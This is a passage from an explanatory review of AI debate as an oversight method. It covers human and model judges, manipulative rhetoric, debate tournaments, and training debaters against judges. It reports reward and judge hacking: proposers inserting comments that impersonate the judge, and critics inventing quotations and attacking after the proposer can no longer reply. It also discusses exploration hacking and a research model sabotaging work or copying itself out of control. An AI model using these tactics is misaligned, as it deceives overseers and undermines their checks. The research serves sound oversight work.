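Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. After debates, average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and it partly predicted accuracy. In the debate-only and human discussion groups, about 28% of people were at least 85% confident, and those people were right 75% of the time.

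Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak. After the debate, 89 people answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The second question may have been easier, and 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing.

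The answer key has problems too. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. Their "false" statement about supersonic flight is partly true, since the US government funded development of a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled it in 1971. A judge persuaded by the debater defending that statement may not have judged badly.

### Model judges and panels

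The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The paper's title overstates the contrast with people. Most of these models already got the facts right, so they had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost 7.8 points after consultancy, slightly more than the 6.3 points it lost after debate.

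Going by the first column of figures, someone who asked any of the five larger models directly would have been right about 85% to 93% of the time, far more often than the people who read debates. Deferring to a model would therefore have worked better here, provided it answered honestly, but debate is supposed to help when people can't assume honesty.

To give the models mistaken beliefs like those of the human judges, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with a false one, which suggests that it often deferred to the consultant. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved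 from 4% to 20% after debate. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise beliefs, because the instructions told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which theorists have proposed as a defence against errors that a single judge would repeat. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes. The share of groups whose majority was right rose significantly, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the share also rose significantly, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

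Weighting improved the final result in only two groups on net, so it may not matter much. Voting itself helped about as much as one would expect, since if three people are each right 58.6% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 63% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the human discussion groups, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

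Panels of models were less successful. Votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.5% of the time before debate and 53.8% after, a difference that could be due to chance. But Carro and colleagues had given a false belief to most members of half the panels, and a true one to most members of the other half. Since the copies mostly stuck to their assigned beliefs, the panels' accuracy was almost bound to be near 50%. The experiment therefore tests whether debate can overturn a shared mistake, and is little evidence of how well an ordinary jury of models would do.

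Discussion often made answers worse. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when no consensus was required, outvoted copies gave up right answers 25.8% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven that mixed five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. This suggests that diversity helps, but the panel members also had varied personas, so it's unclear which kind of diversity mattered. Adding more copies of the same model didn't significantly improve any protocol.

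### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Neither side in those debates had instructions to exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates in which one side had such instructions. The debates were about four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Both could use only facts from the story.

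Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring** relies on people's tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive.
- **Verbosity** makes a speech longer, including by adding another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** are arguments that sound valid but aren't, such as claiming that one event caused another because it came first.
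- **Jargon** uses technical or legal language to sound more authoritative.

Each technique appeared on the culprit's side of the argument in some debates and on the innocent suspect's side in others. Including the four original debates, there were 68 in total, and 369 people each judged one.

The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time with such a technique, and about 41% if only the opponent used one. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, so the study shows that the techniques work as a group but doesn't establish which ones work.

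Liu and colleagues also showed each rewritten debate to six models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side with the technique and none changed the other way. Otherwise they rewrote it again. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of ordinary verbosity or jargon. But a debater trying to win could screen its arguments in a similar way, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters did with best-of-N.

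A more serious limitation is that Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument without changing the other side's speeches. If the new version contained a fallacy, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the old version and couldn't point the fallacy out. The experiment shows that people can fall for these techniques when they read arguments from both sides, but not what happens when an opponent is free to expose them. Giving an opponent that chance is the main reason for holding a debate.

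After giving their verdicts, only 88 people, or about 30%, correctly identified the side that had used one of the techniques. They had sided with it in 48% of their verdicts, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a technique may help people resist it, but some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The order of the speeches may have mattered more than any technique. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so part of the gap could be because some stories were harder than others.

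### Whether the results conflict

The findings of Carro and colleagues are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, and found that debate helps on average when neither side is told to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation, but didn't ask people for a verdict before the debate, so their experiment can't show whether debate helped. The results by speaking order imply that people named the right culprit only about 52% of the time, but they might have done worse without a debate.

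Both effects could easily occur together, and they are about the same size. Suppose a judge is right 58.6% of the time after an ordinary debate, as in Carro and colleagues' combined groups. If the dishonest debater alone used rhetoric as effective as that in the detective debates, and the effects simply added up, the judge would be right about 50% of the time and the debate would have no benefit. This is only an illustration, because the subjects and formats differ, but it shows that a gain of ten points leaves little protection against manipulation.

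An honest debater could use the same techniques, which might cancel the effect, but no debate in the experiment had manipulation on both sides. A strict word limit, such as the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' debates, would also help because it leaves little room for verbosity. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence. In their study, people who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though this may be because physical evidence was more useful in the easier stories.

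Persuasiveness helped the honest side more on the reading tasks, but judges there relied on verified quotations, which the detective debates lacked. Liu and colleagues' main analysis also combines honest and dishonest uses of each technique, so it can't show which side gains more. A better test would ask people for a verdict before and after each debate and let the opponent respond to the manipulated speech.

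## Using debates to score and rank models

Researchers also hold many debates and turn the results into a score for each model, instead of using debates to check single answers. In a related method, several judge models discuss an output before grading it. Some competitions score debating skill itself.

### Tournaments between models

In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a tournament that runs without people. One model writes questions in eight categories, such as mathematics, coding and role play, and two contestants, A and B, debate each question for three rounds. In the first round, A answers the question, B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A replies. They swap roles in the second round and question each other in the third. Each contestant therefore asks questions to expose the other's weaknesses, whereas in an interview only the examiner asks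 questions. Five highly ranked models, none from either contestant's family, then judge the debate and read one another's reasons before casting their final votes.

In one debate, the question was how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "LETTER". The answer is 180, but Yi-34B-Chat miscounted the repeated letters and miscalculated the factorials. Claude 3 Haiku pointed out both mistakes and asked about "BANANA", for which the answer is 60. Yi got the factorials wrong again.

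The Elo system, which comes from chess, can convert such results into ratings. It first calculates the score that A should expect against B, using the same curve as Engels and colleagues' model of judges and debaters:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

After the debate, A's rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is A's expected score given the two ratings, and K limits how far one result can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, A's rating is 1,600 and B's is 1,500, so E is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and B loses the same number. If A loses, it drops about 20.5 points, because the ratings made a loss less likely than a win.

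Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. If A beats B and then loses to it, A ends on 1,590.1, but if A loses first and then wins, it ends on 1,592.8. Zhao and colleagues calculate their ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which uses the same curve but fits all the results at once, so the order doesn't matter.

In one study, a ranking of 15 models based on debates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, where 1 means an identical order. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 fixed questions, reached 0.89. In an earlier test with nine models, the correlation was 0.917 with debates and 0.867 when the judges saw only the contestants' first answers. With so few models, that difference amounts to three swaps between neighbours in the ranking, which is weak evidence that the debates helped. Agreement with Chatbot Arena also shows only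 that the judges share the voters' preferences, not that the winners are right more often.

### Debates about the official answer

In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) turn existing benchmarks into debates. One model receives the official answer and defends it. Its opponent is told that this answer is wrong and has to propose and defend an alternative. The judge sees only the question and the debate, and can pick a winner or ask for another round, up to five. If the judge still hasn't picked a winner, the model defending the official answer wins.

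Eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model debated every other model in both roles, so it took part in 1,000 debates. DeepSeek V3 won 759 of them and Mistral 7B won 230. The ranking by debate wins was close to the ranking by ordinary accuracy on the same questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (calculated from the published ranks).

To test whether memorised answers help, Cao and Zhao trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions.

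| | Original Llama | Llama trained on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the questions | 50% | 82% |
| Debates won against the original | 50% (in theory) | 46% |
| Debates won against DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 16% |
| Of those defending the official answer | 22% | 26% |
| Of those opposing it | 12% | 6% |

Cao and Zhao say that the trained model debated worse, but each overall win rate comes from about 100 debates, so the drops could easily be due to chance. More importantly, a 32-point gain in accuracy gave the model no visible advantage, partly because the defender is given the official answer and gains little from remembering it. For the same reason, a model that can work out the answer itself has no advantage unless it can also argue for it better. A model that had memorised explanations as well as answers might still benefit.

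In a smaller tournament with four debaters, six of seven judges produced the same ranking. The seventh, Mistral 7B, often failed to give a usable verdict. Each failure counted as a win for the defender, so all four debaters finished with about 150 wins. Weaker judges separated the debaters less clearly. GPT-4o gave the best debater 215 wins and the worst 68, while Llama 3.1 8B gave them 167 and 127.

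Cao and Zhao go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that weak judges could use this method to assess superintelligent models. Their four debaters differed greatly in ability, which makes them much easier to rank than two debaters that are both far more capable than the judge.

They also prefer the TrueSkill rating system to Bradley–Terry, because DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry rating rose from 1,963 to 1,981 when a new model joined. But the other ten models' ratings rose by 23 to 28 points at the same time, so the gaps between ratings, which are all that matter for predicting who will win, hardly changed.

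### Judges that confer before grading

Early studies favoured discussion between judges. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2023 method called PRD reduces the bias of relying on one judge by having two models discuss an evaluation and giving more voting weight to stronger reviewers. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) credits ChatEval (2024) with showing that debate among several models improves the grading of open-ended answers. In *Auto-Arena*, discussion raised the chance that two judges agreed from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% agreement between people grading MT-Bench. But judges may also agree more because they copy one another, and models often adopt wrong answers that others suggest.

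Laddha and colleagues tested small models (up to 14 billion parameters) as judges on a task where each verdict was either right or wrong. Each judge read a question, its reference answer and another model's solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the discussions, three judges first gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. The table shows four of the seven main trios.

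| Judges | Accuracy after discussion | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.52% | 87.81% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.89% | 85.96% |

None of the seven trios of judges beat its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a one-word verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident but wrong judge can persuade one that was right. They think discussion may still help with open-ended grading, where judges have more to discuss.

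Weak members probably explain some of the loss in the mixed trios. Both trios did about a point better than their members' average, so discussion might still help someone who didn't know which judge was best. Comparing each trio with a plain vote by the same three judges would better measure the effect of discussion.

Juries that voted without discussion were barely more accurate than their best member. The best of ten three-member juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4, its best member. If the three judges' errors had been independent, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time, so Laddha and colleagues infer that the best judges share most of their mistakes.

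Some of these shared mistakes may instead be errors in the marking, because a program decided which solutions were correct. The five best judges each agreed with the program on 87.8% to 88.0% of solutions to a set of easy science questions, and on 79.4% to 79.7% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Laddha and colleagues blame the low HellaSwag scores on the common sense the test requires, but judges who have the reference answer shouldn't need much. The scores might be so similar because the program marked the same solutions wrongly for every judge, which no jury could correct.

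Because these judges had the reference answer, the experiment also doesn't show whether discussion would help judges who can't check an answer.

### Scoring debating skill

The Touché competition's 2025 task on retrieval-augmented debate measures how well a system argues. The system searches a collection of arguments and uses what it finds to reply to a simulated user. Annotators then check each reply against philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation. Roughly, the reply should say enough but not too much (Quantity), be true and well supported (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner).

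In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) analysed the results, including those of their own team's six systems. GPT-4.1 did best of the six, with an average of 0.70 over the four maxims, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65. The other four scored below the organisers' simple baseline, which got 0.62. On the Quality maxim, the baseline scored 1.00 and GPT-4.1 only 0.17.

The same six models also served as judges, and their average scores put all six systems above the baseline. The judges agreed closely with one another, especially within a family. Scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a correlation of 0.84. But the judges predicted the annotators' decisions poorly. The best had an average F1 of 0.64, below the 0.67 of a baseline that apparently approved every reply. Agreement between model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, particularly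 when they come from the same family.

"Quality" may be too broad to judge consistently, since it includes factual accuracy, support from evidence and sound reasoning. Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend scoring these separately. Even a narrower score can stop being useful if systems do too well on it. For example, the system in *R-Debater* (2025), which retrieves past arguments, scored close to the maximum for logic with every underlying model, so the logic score can't show which version reasons best.

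In *The Confident Liar* (2026), Keramati, Cheok and colleagues graded each debater's reasoning separately from the final answer, because a debater can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They also tested whether a debater's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives its own words, can reveal seriously flawed reasoning. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, confidence scored 0.80 for the model making the case and 0.63 for its critic. These figures come only from debates about essay grading.

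### What a win measures

A model may win debates because it knows more, argues more persuasively, is more willing to defend a falsehood, or has habits the judge likes. Persuasion seems to matter a great deal in Cao and Zhao's tournament. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates. Cao and Zhao take this as evidence that the method detects real competence, but it also means that the judge, GPT-4o, preferred an answer marked wrong in about 90% of those debates. A few official answers may be mistaken, but surely not that many. The judge was also told that it didn't need to work out the correct answer, only which side was more convincing.

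A model's win rate doesn't show whether its success depends on being right. If models defend right and wrong answers equally often, one that wins 90% of debates when right and 30% when wrong has the same 60% win rate as one that wins 60% either way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a small positive link between a model's skill at winning and how much its debates help judges find the truth. The study used reading questions about a text the judge couldn't see, so the link may not hold elsewhere.

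Willingness to defend a falsehood can also affect scores. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) instructs each model to "zealously support" its assigned side, so a model that honestly concedes a point may lose. At Touché, GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue against a simulated user who said the Earth is round, but it agreed with the user instead. The annotators failed the reply on all four maxims for agreeing, while all six model judges passed it on all four.

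Researchers use several controls to remove unwanted influences on the score:

| Control | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each model argues both sides of every question | The advantage of having the easier side | Rewards for defending falsehoods well |
| Each model speaks first equally often | The advantage of a speaking position | The judge's preference for a position within each debate |
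| Both models have the same length limit | Most of the advantage of writing more | The judge's other preferences about style |
| The experimenter knows the right answer | Doubt about whether the judge chose correctly | Errors in the answer key |

Zhao and colleagues randomly choose which contestant starts. The starter also has the last word, so a contestant that happens to start more often could benefit. Holding every debate twice, once in each order, would prevent this. The researchers also limit each answer to 300 or 400 words, depending on the type of question, and tell judges to choose the shorter answer when two are equally good. That instruction might replace a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

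Cao and Zhao swap the sides but use contestants as judges. GPT-4o judged the main tournament and finished only fifth, so it probably didn't favour itself much. But in a second tournament on 448 graduate-level science questions, Llama 4 Scout judged and won 78% to 87% of its debates against each opponent. It would take an outside judge to tell how much of that lead is real.

Knowing the right answers helps only if the scoring uses them, but Cao and Zhao's main score counts a win for the official answer and a win for the alternative equally. When they rank the models only by wins defending the official answer, the top nine finish in the same order as in the full results. This makes the ranking look more reliable, but it also suggests that the models best at defending right answers are often the best at getting wrong ones accepted.

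## What happens when models are optimised to win over the judge

Tournaments score models without changing them, but a developer can also train models on a judge's verdicts or keep only the answers the judge rates highest. Either can lead to *judge hacking*, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting flaws in its judgement instead of by being right. A judge that is accurate about today's models may be much less accurate about models that have adapted to it.

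In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how far this can go without a critic. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them according to a judge model's confidence that the final answer was right. The judges were *frozen* (training never changed them) and didn't see the correct answers. The table shows how the smaller model's answers to 200 new problems changed over 150 training steps.

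| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. Even the 7B judge accepted some simple mistakes. In one solution, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

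A second judge may not reveal the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that reason before deciding learned to write adversarial answers. These answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark judged by another model.

### Whether truth pays better than falsehood

A judge's accuracy on today's models doesn't show what those models would gain by lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring this directly by running a protocol twice on the same question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, to which the judge gives probability p₁. In the other it argues for the false answer, to which the judge gives probability p₂. The model's score in each run is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to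 the answer the model defended, so the *agent score difference* is log p₁ − log p₂. If the difference is positive, the model scores higher by arguing for the true answer.

In this invented example, a model currently chooses to defend the right answer on 90% of questions. The last two columns show the average probability that the judge assigns to the right answer, first with this model and then with one that defends the right answer on only 50% of questions.

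| Judge | p₁ | p₂ | Agent score difference | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers lies | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 81.5% | 47.5% |
| Checks some claims | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 79% | 75% |

Only the judge who checks claims gives the model a reason to be honest, even though that judge looks worst with the current model. The judge who believes everything looks best only because the model is already honest. Such a judge would also do well in practice. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics questions, and it chose the right one more than 90% of the time.

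When two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored. So p₂ equals 1 − p₁, and the agent score difference measures the same thing as the judge's accuracy. In consultancy, p₁ and p₂ come from separate conversations, and the judge may believe the model in both.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42 and consultancy 0.28 to 0.37, while the judge scored 1.24 without help. Debate was therefore only slightly better than no help, and most of its lead over consultancy came from consultancy lowering the score.

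The researchers think consultancy did badly because the judge could ask questions, which gave the consultant more chances to manipulate it. A single argument without questions scored 1.23, which fits this explanation. However, the consultants were also given different instructions. They were told that their arguments didn't have to be correct, which may have made them more misleading.

The experiment used models that argued for whichever side they were told to. It shows what the incentives favour, but we can only learn how models respond to those incentives by training them.

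### What training debaters showed in 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. Its debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, practised against itself on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The training favoured speeches that left the judge more confident in the debater's side, and it raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such improvement.

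In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael said that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiment had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When consultants argue for the right and wrong answers equally often, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time. Much of debate's lead in that experiment therefore came from the judge's readiness to believe the consultant. In the training study, GPT-4-Turbo initially agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers first had to train it on human verdicts to make it less trusting.

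They also tried a stronger baseline, *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither consultant sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so hearing both sides mattered more than rebuttal. The judge still didn't become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. But the consultants had been trained to persuade a judge who heard only one side, which may not have prepared them for a direct comparison.

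All of this work measured how accurate the judge was when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Michael said in his talk that the real aim was to train models to be more accurate themselves, which nobody had yet shown debate could do.

### Training a critic against the proposer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind across a capability gap. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts provide the reward. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash model acted as both the proposer, which solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic, which argued against the solutions in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

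The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller frozen model that could solve about 67% of new problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

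| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for many more training steps, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising.

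Kenton and colleagues track judge hacking with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If the judge accepts *a* right answers, rejects *b* wrong ones, accepts *c* wrong ones and rejects *d* right ones, the coefficient is

(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

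Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.61. If the model then learns to persuade the judge without getting more answers right, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The model's reward would rise from 72 to 96, but the coefficient would fall to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

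Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer didn't learn to do this. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

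The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points at the peak, because someone without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But it may not be entirely due to the critic. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and trained the proposer on only half of each batch. Both would slow judge hacking even if the critic did nothing. Training a baseline at the same pace would show how much the critic contributed. The gain at the peak is also less certain than the reported 99.9% probability, which was calculated by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

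### Limits on what the critic can say

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit is crude because it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

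They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge lost accuracy faster, but letting the proposer rebut the critique slowed the decline. The proposer then became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal added nothing, as in the experiments with fixed models.

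The arguments themselves were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer responded using capital letters and made accusations of its own. The rebuttals may have helped mainly by drawing the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it. Here the judge may be part of the cause, since its verdicts may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

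### A critic that learned to fool the judge

Another group ran a similar experiment in 2026 and saw much more judge hacking. They trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on harder problems from MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, and did better than it did with consultancy but worse than when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer format, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

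The proposer could improve while the verdicts got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that receive above-average reward. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then receive five times as much reward on average, so the proposer still learns to solve problems. But someone who used the same judge to check answers would reject 90% of the correct ones. Improvement in a model after debate training therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are reliable.

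Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so the other group had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The length of the critiques probably mattered more. Each speech could run to 768 tokens (several hundred words), and Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure when they set no word limit. The weaker judge probably made things worse, although the critic also learned to mislead a stronger judge, more slowly. The other group partly blames letting the critic speak last, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. The Qwen results come from a single run of each format, so some of the difference could be chance.

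Kenton and colleagues also say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang questions whether this gap is what matters, because in one planned comparison the judge's own ability seemed to matter more. A 3B judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a 7B judge, even though the 7B judge faced a stronger model and had a smaller lead over it. However, all but one of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the results provide little evidence about judging a much more capable model.

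### Selecting the most convincing answers

Training is expensive, so researchers also imitate it with best-of-N selection, in which they sample N answers from a model and keep the one the judge rates highest. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a mistake that is especially convincing to the judge. A single answer has a 5% chance of containing such a mistake, but the highest-rated of 20 has a 64% chance. Selection can therefore expose a judge's weaknesses without changing the model.

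Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used this method in 2026 to test whether the critic has to adapt to the proposer. For each of 28 questions on programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then vary how strongly each side selected for its most effective arguments.

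Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer less accurate on the programming questions but raised its accuracy by 20 points on the puzzles, so a judge can be useful even without a critic. Adding a critic largely prevented the loss on programming, but choosing the critic's most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

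These results suggest that an ordinary critic is enough, whereas Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Both findings can be true. Selection only chooses among answers a model would already write, so it would probably never turn up a trick as strange as impersonating the judge. Training can make such a trick routine, and a critic that doesn't adapt may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment's test was also too noisy to detect small benefits from a better critic.

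A 2026 update of Irving and colleagues' experiment with images suggests how an opponent can help without telling the judge much. The judge saw only four of an image's 36 squares. A consultant made a claim about what the image showed and chose the squares to support it. In a debate, an opponent chose half of those four. The researchers varied how selective the players were, from choosing at random to always making the best move against a frozen judge.

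Across six sets of images, the consultant's claims became 3.1 to 22.8 points less accurate as the consultant went from random choice to full selection. In debates, accuracy ended close to its starting level, between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above it. That starting level was the accuracy the judge would reach by averaging its verdicts over all 58,905 possible sets of four squares. Debate never beat this averaging by more than 2.9 points. The opponent mostly stopped the proposer from showing the few sets of squares that would fool the judge.

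When the researchers trained the judge on the squares the players chose and told it what the players claimed, having an opponent no longer helped. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best debate format 94.1%. But this training required correct labels, which nobody has for questions that evaluators can't check. The ensemble also works unusually well on images, because a few random squares often reveal something about the whole, whereas a few random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about the plot.

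### What a safety case would need besides accurate verdicts

A developer who wanted to rely on debate training would need to show more than that the judge is usually right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else is missing. A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for a model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four claims:

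1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the model makes mistakes in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Accurate verdicts mainly support the second claim, which also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to solve this problem, but it gives useful answers only when arguments are stable.

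The first claim is difficult to establish because a model could deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which is called *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Kenton and colleagues pitted earlier and later versions of their debaters against each other and found no consistent improvement after about 40% of training. This shows that learning had levelled off, but not that the debaters had found their best strategies. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further against a fixed proposer to see whether the proposer's reward drops. They also suggest several other approaches, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

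The fourth claim depends on how the company uses the model. If 1% of 1,000 research tasks go wrong, the company has to be able to tolerate ten bad results, even if the model chose which ten. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose running the model in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then resetting everything. A low average error rate wouldn't be enough if one mistake could be disastrous. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that lets a model copy itself out of the company's control.

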